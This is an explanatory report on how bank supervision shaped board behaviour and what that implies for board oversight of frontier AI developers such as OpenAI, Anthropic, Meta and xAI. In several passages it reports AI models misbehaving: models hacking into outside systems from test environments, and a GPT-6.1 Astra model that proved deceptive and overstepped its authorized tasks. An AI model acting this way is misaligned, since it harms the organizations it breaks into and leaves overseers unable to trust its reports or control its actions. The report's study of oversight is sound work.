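In August 2017, Australia's financial intelligence agency sued Commonwealth Bank, the country's largest lender, for repeatedly breaching money-laundering laws. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks, insurers and pension funds, then appointed a three-person panel to examine the bank's governance, culture and accountability. APRA (2018) released the panel's final report on May 1, 2018. The panel found complacency "from the top down" and concluded that financial success had "dulled the senses" of senior management, according to the Bloomberg article *Commonwealth Bank's Success 'Dulled Senses,' APRA Inquiry Finds*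 (2018).

APRA required the bank to hold another A$1 billion of capital until it had dealt with the panel's 35 recommendations. This cut the bank's core capital ratio by 0.27 percentage points, to 9.8 percent, according to *Commonwealth Bank hit by A$1bn op risk add-on*. The bank also signed an enforceable undertaking, a promise that APRA can ask a court to enforce. Commonwealth Bank (2018) announced that it had 60 days to agree a plan with APRA that named the executive responsible for each repair, and that an independent reviewer would report to APRA every three months.

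APRA approved the plan on June 29, 2018, and reduced the capital charge in November 2020. Commonwealth Bank (2021) announced in October 2021 that it had completed the plan, about three and a half years after signing the undertaking.

| | Wells Fargo | Commonwealth Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Main lever | Asset cap, February 2018 | A$1 billion capital charge, May 2018 |
| Who identified the repairs | Mostly the bank | An outside panel |
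| Supervisor's approval of the plan | Not in the first two years | After about two months |
| First relief | June 2025 | November 2020 |

Commonwealth Bank's penalty was much cheaper than Wells Fargo's, yet it produced the faster result. If shareholders' money costs a bank six percentage points more a year than borrowing, holding another A$1 billion of it costs about A$60 million a year. Commonwealth Bank earned more than A$9 billion in 2018. On cost alone, its board had much less reason to hurry than Wells Fargo's.

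The panel's list probably helped. Commonwealth Bank knew from the start what it had to do, while Wells Fargo spent years trying to write an acceptable plan. The consulting firm Promontory drafted a compliance plan for Wells Fargo and was the independent reviewer at Commonwealth Bank. But the two supervisors may also have set different standards, and Wells Fargo had several other orders to satisfy at once.

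Commonwealth Bank had other reasons to change. In June 2018 it agreed to pay A$700 million to settle the money-laundering case. A royal commission, the most powerful kind of public inquiry in Australia, questioned bank executives on live broadcasts through much of that year. A new chief executive, Matt Comyn, had started in April, and a law making senior bankers accountable for their areas took effect for the largest banks in July. Together, these probably influenced the bank more than the capital charge did. Completing the 35 recommendations also doesn't show that the bank harmed fewer customers.

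APRA then used the case to put pressure on companies it had not investigated. MinterEllison's *Final APRA report into CBA culture released* (2018) notes that APRA told them the panel's findings offered "important insight for all institutions". In June 2018 it asked the boards of 36 large banks, insurers and pension funds to assess themselves against those findings. In July 2019 it raised the capital requirements of the other three major banks, ANZ, National Australia Bank and Westpac, by A$500 million each because of weaknesses they had reported in their self-assessments.

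APRA had raised both p and F for these boards without waiting for a scandal. A board that had to sign an assessment could no longer plausibly say that it hadn't considered the problem. But the three banks were penalized for weaknesses they had disclosed, so a board asked for another assessment has a reason to be less frank.

### What the calculation leaves out

Companies can include some of the damage to their reputation in F. Levitt reports that Wells Fargo's staff talked most about removing the "black mark", which hurt morale and made dealing with clients harder. Other banks noticed, and in October 2024 Citigroup's shares fell 5 percent after its chief executive answered vaguely when asked whether the bank was under a secret asset cap.

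Directors also risk their reputations, so $5,000 understates what they could lose. Wells Fargo paid Quigley $417,004 for his work on its boards in 2018. If a director earning $400,000 a year has a 2 percent chance of losing the seat five years early, the expected loss is $40,000, eight times the $5,000 for an insured lawsuit. The damage beyond that seat may be limited, however. Quigley was still chairman of the oil company Hess when he testified about his resignation from Wells Fargo.

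The calculation also leaves out professional norms, meaning what directors and risk managers think a well-run company does. After 2008, according to the Republican staff, other large banks built firm-wide risk systems, while Wells Fargo told its division heads to "run it like you own it". All of them faced the same supervisors and similar penalties, so p and F cannot easily explain the difference. Norms might explain it, since risk managers who move between banks carry their habits with them. But the other banks had taken larger losses in the crisis, so they may have expected to gain more from better controls.

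Boards depend on managers for their estimates of C, p and F. The Republican staff found that Sloan's team gave Wells Fargo's directors incomplete and overly optimistic information. Until 2017, the bank also had a policy that let it withhold information from the board and regulators under attorney-client privilege. Supervisors can mislead a board too. In April 2015 the OCC called the retail bank's handling of complaints satisfactory, but in June it issued an MRA on complaints.

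Even a well-informed board has limited time. According to a CFPB examiner's notes, Quigley complained in November 2016, two months after the fines, that the board was spending too much time on sales practices and wanted less detail in its papers. Duke later asked the CFPB why it was writing to her instead of the manager in charge. Levitt reports that Federal Reserve officials imposed the cap largely to get the bank's undivided attention. A penalty can therefore work by moving a subject up the board's agenda, even if no director calculates p times F.

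Finally, a board may honestly think that the supervisor is wrong. Complying then has a further drawback, because the company would be following what the board considers bad advice. Supervisors do sometimes change their minds, as the OCC and FDIC did when they withdrew the guidance on leveraged lending. Outsiders can rarely tell this kind of disagreement from neglect unless the board writes down its reasons. Two Wells Fargo directors objected to the penalty and the publicity, but neither argued that the bank's controls were sound. Duke told the Federal Reserve that the asset cap was outside its objectives, and Karen Peetz, who chaired the risk committee, asked the OCC to consider leaving its power to remove directors out of a press release.

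## What are the boards of frontier AI companies asked to do now?

Examiners can write to the directors of a bank that ignores guidance and, in the worst case, stop the bank from growing. In December 2026 no American authority examined frontier AI companies this way. Their boards faced a voluntary accord, a California law that barely mentions directors, a European code that describes a board committee, and some promises of their own. The federal government had also shown that it could take a model off the market.

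| Source | Does it bind? | What it asks of the board | What happens to a company that falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord, September 2026 | No | An independent committee that hears from control teams and auditors | Nothing specified |
| EU code of practice, July 2025 | No, but it is a way of complying with a law that does | Give a committee or other independent body oversight of the gravest risks | Fines under the EU's AI Act |
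| OpenAI's commitments to two attorneys general, October 2025 | Partly | Keep a safety committee that can halt a release | Action by the attorneys general |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Yes | Receive employees' safety reports every quarter | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Yes, once in force | No task for directors by name | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
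| Federal testing before release, June 2026 | Officially not | Nothing | Unclear, though one company had to withdraw two models |

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's now-preferred term for artificial intelligence. Its formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia.

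The companies agreed that anyone training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of controls and audits, which Mascellino (2026) describes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems.
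2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent board committee oversees all of this, receives reports from the control teams and from both sets of auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The companies had a recent reason to mention hacking. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organizations' systems from test environments, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents.

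The arrangement resembles the one at large banks, which separate the staff who take risks from the risk managers and auditors who check on them and report to a board committee. SVB had such a committee, but it did not stop the losses on the bank's bonds. Banks also have examiners who test whether the system works, but the Accord has no equivalent. Under the Accord's clause on the board committee, directors oversee, receive reports and see that problems get fixed. The clause does not specify whom the committee must be independent of, how often it should meet or whether it can stop a release.

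Most of the people who signed also lacked the power to ensure that the committee would be created. Under Delaware law, a board creates its own committees, so a chief executive can only ask for one. Zuckerberg and Musk are exceptions because each controls enough votes to choose his company's directors.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called the Accord only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility". The signatories left open the possibility of later turning the measures into laws or regulations.

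The Accord might still matter in court indirectly. Federal law bans deceptive business practices, and a listed company can be sued for misleading investors. A company that falsely announced it had a working committee could be liable on either ground. But a board can avoid that risk by saying nothing, so the risk gives directors more reason to check the company's public statements than to set up the committee.

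### What the signatories' boards have done since

There is little public evidence that the Accord has changed any signatory's board. OpenAI has done the most visible work on outside assessment. In November it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would work inside the company to evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The protocols cover conflicts of interest, conversations with employees and publication. This arrangement is close to the Accord's provisions for outside evaluators. For the board, the most important question is whether the assessors can take a bad result to directors without going through the managers whose work they are assessing.

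In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's securities filing to mean that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators even if other companies didn't, but would slow development only if the whole industry did.

There is little public information about what the boards of Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia have done. Their directors may have given the job to an existing audit committee, which would not require an announcement. American listed companies must describe the board's role in overseeing risk in the documents they send shareholders before each annual meeting. Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Nvidia usually hold their meetings in late spring or early summer, so their 2027 documents should be the first good chance to compare what boards did.

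### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They would not apply to a developer that trained an equally dangerous model with less computing.

A company covered by the law must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of contributing, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. The framework must also describe the governance practices that ensure staff carry it out. The company must follow the framework and may not make materially false statements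 about whether it has. It must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if they put lives in imminent danger.

The company sets its own thresholds and safeguards in a framework, and the law requires it to follow them. The FDIC has pursued directors of failed banks on a similar principle, mostly over loans that broke the banks' own policies. But a careful lawyer can write a framework too vague to break. The law partly addresses this by requiring a company to publish any material change within 30 days and justify it, so outsiders can at least see a framework getting weaker.

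The law mentions directors in only one provision. Companies must let employees who work on safety risks report dangers anonymously, and must share the reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with anyone the report accuses of wrongdoing. The provision is small, but it gives directors information that management did not write, which is also why examiners' findings are useful to a bank's board. A director who had read such a report would also find it harder to deny knowing about a danger if shareholders sued.

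Only the attorney general can seek penalties, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes. Many violations would cost more, but a board comparing the expected fine with the cost of compliance would hardly notice the fine.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will take effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and lawmakers then amended it to follow California's law closely. Companies will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

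New York's law differs most in who will administer it. It creates an office for frontier AI inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers. The office could in time work like a bank supervisor, examining companies regularly and writing to their boards, or it could do little more than collect incident reports. The statute gives boards no separate task, so its effect on them will depend largely on how far the office adopts the department's supervisory practices.

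Boards also have to guess how long the state laws will last. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

### Europe's code of practice

Since August 2, 2025, the EU's AI Act, a binding law, has required companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models in Europe to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include help with weapons and loss of control over a model. The Act presumes that a model poses such risks if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

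The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission, was published in July 2025 and explains one way to comply with the EU AI Act. Like supervisory guidance, it is voluntary, and departing from it is not in itself illegal. The large difference is that companies that sign and follow the code get a recognized way to show that they are obeying the Act, while those that don't sign have to persuade the Commission by other means.

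Its chapter on safety and security has the most detailed description of a board's job in any of these documents. A signatory has to divide responsibility for systemic risk among several levels of the company. It can satisfy this measure by doing four things:

- giving a specific committee of the supervisory board, such as a risk or audit committee, or another independent body, the job of overseeing how the company manages the risk;
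- making particular executives responsible for the risks that their own work creates;
- putting an executive who does not run research or product development in charge of supporting and monitoring that work;
- having someone, such as a chief audit executive, assure the board that the system is adequate.

The third item is roughly the role of a bank's chief risk officer, which SVB left empty for eight months. The code also asks companies to give these people enough money, staff and access to information.

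OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the board provisions. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta is therefore the only one of the five developers that has accepted a board committee in the American accord but not in the European code, though the Act applies to it either way.

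The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2, 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue pace, 3 percent of a year's revenue would be about $2 billion, roughly two thousand times California's maximum penalty for one violation.

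A board would notice a fine that large. But the Commission's powers were only four months old in December 2026, too new to show how often it will use them. Any fine would also be for failing to manage risk, and a missing board committee would be only part of the evidence.

### Testing before release, and a forced withdrawal

American federal policy is harder to place on the scale. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and explicitly ruled out a licensing requirement. Yet on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive technology abroad, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request.

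*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 Lawfare article, describes the result as licensing in practice. It closely resembles bank guidance, since the text is voluntary but backed by an authority with a separate, binding power.

The withdrawal probably cost far more than any fine under state law. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's revenue grew 45 percent between the second and third quarters, which implies about $11.6 billion in the second, or $127 million a day. If the two models brought in a tenth of that, 19 days without them cost about $240 million. Their share of revenue is not public, so the loss could have been smaller or much larger. Some customers will also have switched to Anthropic's other models, which would have reduced it.

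Under the same calculation the bank made, the penalty here is high and its probability is unknown. The Information reported in November 2026 that the administration was refusing to release information on the framework. A bank's directors can read guidance before deciding whether to follow it, but an AI developer's directors may know only what officials have told the company, and outsiders know less. A board in this position has a strong reason to stay on good terms with the government, but less reason to build better controls unless it knows that they would keep its models on the market. The framework also deals with models rather than governance, so it doesn't require directors to do anything.

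### OpenAI's safety committee

OpenAI has the strongest board-level safety powers on paper, because state officials bargained for them. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, so when it wanted to turn its business into a more conventional company, it needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities, not to object. In October 2025 both agreed, in return for commitments.

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of the company, OpenAI Group. The company is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance a stated public purpose with shareholders' financial interests. On safety and security, however, OpenAI agreed that the directors would consider only the mission.

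The Safety and Security Committee is part of the OpenAI Foundation's board, not the company's. It can review how OpenAI develops and releases models and require changes, including halting a release, even one that the company's own risk thresholds would permit. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, is not allowed to sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings and receive the same papers as its directors. OpenAI must notify the attorneys general before making major changes to its governance.

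These terms go well beyond the Accord, since the committee has an explicit power to say no and someone outside the company can complain if OpenAI dismantles it. Their weak point is that nearly all the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the deal closed, so they were largely overseeing themselves. OpenAI promised that within a year at least two Foundation directors would not sit on the company's board. On September 9, 2026, seven weeks before that deadline, Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning language models, announced in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that he was joining the Foundation's board and the safety committee.

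Christiano wrote that there was a meaningful risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI "in the very near term", and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. He also asked outsiders to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". That is a sensible way to judge the committee too, since its meetings are private.

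Like any board committee, the committee depends on what employees tell it. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of the Accord that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If those warnings never reached the committee, its power to halt a release was no help. If they did, the committee, like SVB's compensation committee, knew about a weakness and did not act on it.

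### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic is also a Delaware public benefit corporation. Its founders thought this form was not enough because it lets directors consider the public but does not make them accountable to it, as Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains. They added a trust that owns a special class of shares. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) called this design the company's main innovation. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, and they elect and can remove a majority of the board. According to Anthropic, a recent appointee is Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve when it issued its 2011 guidance on model risk.

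The trust's power is indirect. It chooses directors, who then have to be willing to overrule management. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026) found in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that in early October, shortly before the company filed to sell shares to the public, the trust had filled only three of its four seats on the seven-seat board. The other three directors were Dario Amodei, the chief executive, his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president, and an investors' representative. If the trust's three directors had opposed the other three over a release, Dario Amodei would have broken the tie. The trust could have prevented such a tie by filling its fourth seat.

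Once Anthropic's shares start trading, its seven founders will hold, through their own company, a single share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, according to *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document Anthropic filed with the SEC on October 26. Those matters include the election of directors whom the trust does not choose. This will make Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, which exempt such companies from having a majority of independent directors. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The agreement that governs the trust is not public, so outsiders cannot easily check how hard that would be.

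Delaware law also gives the directors of a public benefit corporation unusual protection. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a director who has no conflict of interest but fails to balance the public purpose properly has not acted in bad faith or disloyally for the purposes of exculpation and indemnification, and so remains eligible for both. Only shareholders can sue over the balancing, so members of the public harmed by the technology cannot enforce the mission. The shareholders who sue must hold 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Directors still have a duty of oversight, but shareholders have difficulty proving bad faith.

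The share sale may worry directors more, because it exposes them to suits under section 11 of the Securities Act over false statements. WorldCom's outside directors paid from their own pockets in such a suit, and a Delaware charter cannot excuse a breach of federal law. Anthropic's directors therefore have a strong personal reason to make sure the filing accurately describes the company's risks, including how it oversees safety, but a much weaker one to make sure the oversight is good. Insurance may not remove that exposure, since a catastrophe could exhaust the company's cover.

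### Companies that their founders control

| Company | Incorporated in | Who can choose most of the board |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Group | Delaware | The OpenAI Foundation |
| Anthropic | Delaware | The Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Meta | Delaware | Mark Zuckerberg |
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | Texas | Elon Musk |
| Alphabet, which owns Google | Delaware | Larry Page and Sergey Brin |

Zuckerberg owns a minority of Meta's shares but has about 60 percent of the votes, because his shares carry ten votes each. Meta can easily form a committee of independent directors, since stock exchanges define independence mainly as having no job or significant business with the company. A director who owes the seat to Zuckerberg can still qualify. So every member of the committee in the Accord could be independent by the usual test and still be someone Zuckerberg could remove.

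Meta already has a stronger model to copy. When the FTC penalized it in 2019 for breaking an earlier privacy order, the new order required an independent privacy committee. An independent nominating committee chooses the members, and dismissing them takes a supermajority of the board. An outside assessor reports to the privacy committee every quarter, and Zuckerberg must personally certify that the company is complying, with civil and criminal penalties possible if the certification is false. The Accord has a similar structure of a committee, an outside assessor and regular reports, but the FTC also specified who picks the members and the penalties if the chief executive certifies falsely. The shareholders who sued Meta's directors over the earlier order waited years for a settlement, while the FTC got its committee as a condition of ending the case.

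Musk has still more freedom. SpaceX, a rocket company in which he holds most of the votes, bought xAI in February 2026, so SpaceX's board now oversees xAI's models. xAI had been a public benefit corporation in Nevada but dropped that status in 2024. SpaceX moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas the same year, after a Delaware judge struck down Musk's pay package at Tesla. Texas lets listed companies require shareholders to hold a 3 percent stake to bring a derivative suit. That would be a high barrier at SpaceX, since the merger valued the combined company at $1.25 trillion and a 3 percent stake would be worth $37.5 billion.

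Founder control need not weaken oversight, because a founder with most of the votes can accept a costly delay without fearing that other shareholders will throw out the board. Amodei has pressed harder than most executives for slower development, and his co-founders' voting share will protect that position from investors. But the result depends on the founder's judgment, and a committee is most useful when that judgment is wrong.

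### Who shelved GPT-6.1 Astra?

The best recent test of safety oversight at a frontier developer came on September 28, 2026, the day before the Accord, when OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the press that the model was too prone to deception and went beyond what users had asked without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within its authorized task and one on reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

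Scrapping Astra 6.1 left OpenAI without a new flagship model just before its annual developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits the company for the decision and notes that it had recently paused work on other models over similar concerns. He rejects the idea that it was a publicity stunt, partly because investors had been reacting badly to news about unsafe models. But he objects to a private company making the choice at all, in what he calls a "seemingly unilateral decision".

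Public accounts show that OpenAI made the decision without a government order, but they don't establish who inside the company made it. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) attributes it to the company, the public explanation came from Jain, an employee, and Jackson does not mention the safety committee. Perhaps managers followed the safety staff's advice and told the committee afterwards. Or the committee may have made clear in advance that it would block a model with these scores, and so influenced the decision without voting. A power to halt releases can affect decisions before it is used, just as banks cut their property lending in 2006 before the guidance was final.

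The case is good evidence that OpenAI's safety tests can stop a launch. It is weak evidence that its directors can stop one that management wants, because nothing public suggests that the committee and management disagreed.

GPT-6.1 also fell short partly by comparison with GPT-6 Astra, the version already on sale, which had serious problems of its own. On the day OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Cancelling the release does not address the risks inside the company, where the recent hacking incidents began. Jain said OpenAI wanted development to be safe whether a model stayed in the company or went to users, but it planned to keep building on the same base model.

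The delay was short. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, and wrote that month in *Managing frontier AI risk* that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. Managers can accept a wait of a few weeks without any pressure from directors. If a model failed the same tests for a year while competitors pulled ahead, OpenAI's committee would face a much harder decision, closer to the one Wells Fargo's board put off for years.

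## Which levers would make board oversight of frontier AI real?

OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release, but most of what it knows about a model comes from the company's employees. Few directors at other developers can halt a release. Executives, researchers and officials have proposed ways to give directors better information, more authority or a stronger reason to use it. Banks' experience is relevant to most of these proposals, though differences between banks and AI developers limit how far it applies.

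### What METR found at Anthropic

Anthropic's risk reports show why directors need a source of information other than management. In its public report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but wrote that the true figure might plausibly exceed two.

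METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, read the private version and calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. That is 1.5 percent below two, a gap much smaller than the uncertainty. METR's own estimate for October was about two, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. "Not yet by a factor of 2" was therefore defensible, but it understated what the company's figures implied. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative.

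The wording mattered because Anthropic's safety policy contains an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the company had crossed it by the autumn. On November 10, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models.

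METR used Anthropic's own numbers, so management could have reached the same view, and the directors may have read the private version. But a director who relied on the public wording, "below two", would have needed to hear from METR to know that the company might have reached a limit it had set for itself. SVB's managers similarly controlled the assumption that determined how far the bank was over its limit on interest-rate risk, although nothing suggests that Anthropic chose its wording to stay under the threshold.

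Sam McCandlish, the executive who applies Anthropic's safety policy, is also one of the founders who will together hold most of the votes once the shares trade. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but a board still has reason to want a second opinion from someone who does not own part of the company.

Publishing an evaluator's findings only partly meets this need. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster. Readers have to trust METR's judgment about the redacted evidence, but directors don't, because Delaware law entitles them to inspect company records for purposes related to their role. An evaluator can show a board evidence that the company has good reasons to keep from the public.

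### How AI developers differ from banks

The FDIC insures deposits at the banks it examines, so it can lose money when a bank fails, and it can recover some of its losses from the bank's directors. No comparable insurer covers the victims of a frontier model. If a model helped someone attack a hospital's computers, most of the loss would fall on the hospital and its patients. If the developer stayed solvent, no receiver would take over the developer's claims against its directors.

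AI regulators could not simply copy the OCC and FDIC rule of November 2026, which bases most findings on harm to the bank's finances or the deposit insurance fund. An AI examiner bound by a similar test would have to ignore a weakness that threatened thousands of people outside the developer but not its earnings.

Bank examiners also compare a bank's conduct with standards of prudent lending that took generations to develop, and AI has few such standards. The companies that signed the White House Accord agreed to meet regularly to establish them, as Mascellino reports, so developers will largely write the standards they are judged by. Even basic measurements are unsettled. METR's benchmark estimates of how much faster Anthropic's models were improving ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on what it assumed about the difficulty of the test tasks, and most of the alternative assumptions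 fit the data about equally well. The 2006 property ratio changed banks' lending because every bank already reported the figures behind it, and no measure of AI risk has data reported nearly as widely.

Models also change faster than examiners usually work. Anthropic's August report covered the period to July 15. By September 1, METR had published a summary of its tests on a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1. METR's review of the August report's section on automated research came out almost four months after July 15. SVB's supervisors spent more than seven months drafting one informal agreement. An AI developer could replace its best model more than once in that time, and a finding about the old model might no longer apply.

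Frontier AI also has far fewer companies to supervise than banking does. Five developers and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the Accord, while the FDIC alone supervised about 3,000 banks in 2023. A small team of examiners could come to know five companies well. But it would be hard to tell whether the supervision worked, because researchers could not repeat the studies that compared hundreds of closely watched banks with similar ones. Stopping one company's release would also disrupt a large part of the market, which could make officials hesitate.

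Finally, founders choose most of the directors at several developers, whereas most large American banks have no controlling shareholder. A lever that makes directors more willing to resist a founder is of limited use if the founder can replace them.

### Evaluators who work for the board

The closest equivalent to a bank examiner inside an AI company is an embedded evaluator, an outsider with roughly the access of an employee. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposed that every frontier developer accept a team of them to check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains models as well as the finished products. It cited as a precedent the bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees. Anthropic began giving METR this access in October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which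 adds that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research center that hosts some of them. Gyges doubts that an accountant with such ties could legally audit the company. METR is also too small for the job, in his view, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its examiners.

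The terms of METR's work support the point about authority. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only Anthropic's August report to work from when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Misalignment here means models pursuing aims their developers did not intend. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, though it redacted nothing. Before the release of Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days with the model. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and let the company edit the summary. The November assessment went much deeper, but Anthropic could still decline requests, and METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models.

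METR's social ties are a weaker objection, because they haven't kept it from criticizing Anthropic. In May 2026, METR found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and expected the company to revise it (METR, 2026). But the published reviews come from companies that allowed publication. If a company vetoed publication, outsiders might never learn that the review existed.

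Changing whom the evaluators work for would remove part of the problem. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 did this for accountants by making a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring, paying and overseeing a listed company's outside auditor. A safety committee could have the same powers over evaluators and receive their findings before managers comment on them. A statute could also require the company to tell a regulator whenever it ended an evaluator's access.

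The same committee could oversee an internal audit team, as AI governance researcher Jonas Schuett proposes in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*. Internal auditors check whether a company's controls work as management believes. They might have caught the gap described in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. From May 2025 to April 2026, filters meant to stop models from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on contractors' conversations, as Anthropic disclosed in its August report. An auditor could have sampled conversations and checked whether the filter ran on each one, without needing an agreed standard for how dangerous the model was.

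The banking evidence applies better to this lever than to most. Banks that received more of examiners' time had fewer bad loans, and examiners who worked on site learned things that the accounts did not show. However, those examiners could also escalate. Evaluators who can only inform a committee are in a similar position to the San Francisco supervisors in May 2022, who sent SVB's directors a clear letter but did not get them to act in time.

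### A legal duty and a director's signature

The Accord's signatories left open the possibility of turning it into law. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined federal legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. None of the five is specifically about directors, so Congress would have to add the Accord's board committee. It would also have to settle what the Accord left vague, such as whom the committee's members must be independent of, whether they see evaluators' full reports, and how quickly the company must fix a serious weakness.

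A named director could sign a yearly statement, similar to the one New York's Department of Financial Services requires for cybersecurity. Each year, a bank's or insurer's highest-ranking executive and its head of information security must either certify that the company materially complied with the department's requirements or admit that it did not, identify the gaps and give a timetable for closing them. New York's new office for frontier AI will be in the same department, so it could use the same method if legislators gave it the power.

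The statement directors sign could be limited to facts they can check, such as which serious findings remain open, how old they are, who is responsible for each, and whether the committee has met the evaluators without managers in the room. A director could sign that without claiming that the model is safe. A broader statement could leave part-time directors vouching for things only engineers can judge. Good candidates might then refuse the seat, and the rest might sign whatever the company's lawyers had drafted. Opponents made much the same argument against the FDIC's governance standards, which the agency withdrew in 2025.

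Evidence from banking suggests that a director's signature would help establish who knew about a problem, but might not get it fixed. All of Wells Fargo's directors signed the 2018 order that capped the bank's assets, but the plans the bank submitted two months later were too incomplete for the Federal Reserve to evaluate. Nineteenth-century New England bankers took more risk when the law protected more of their families' wealth, but they ran their banks themselves, so the same may not be true of directors who only oversee a company.

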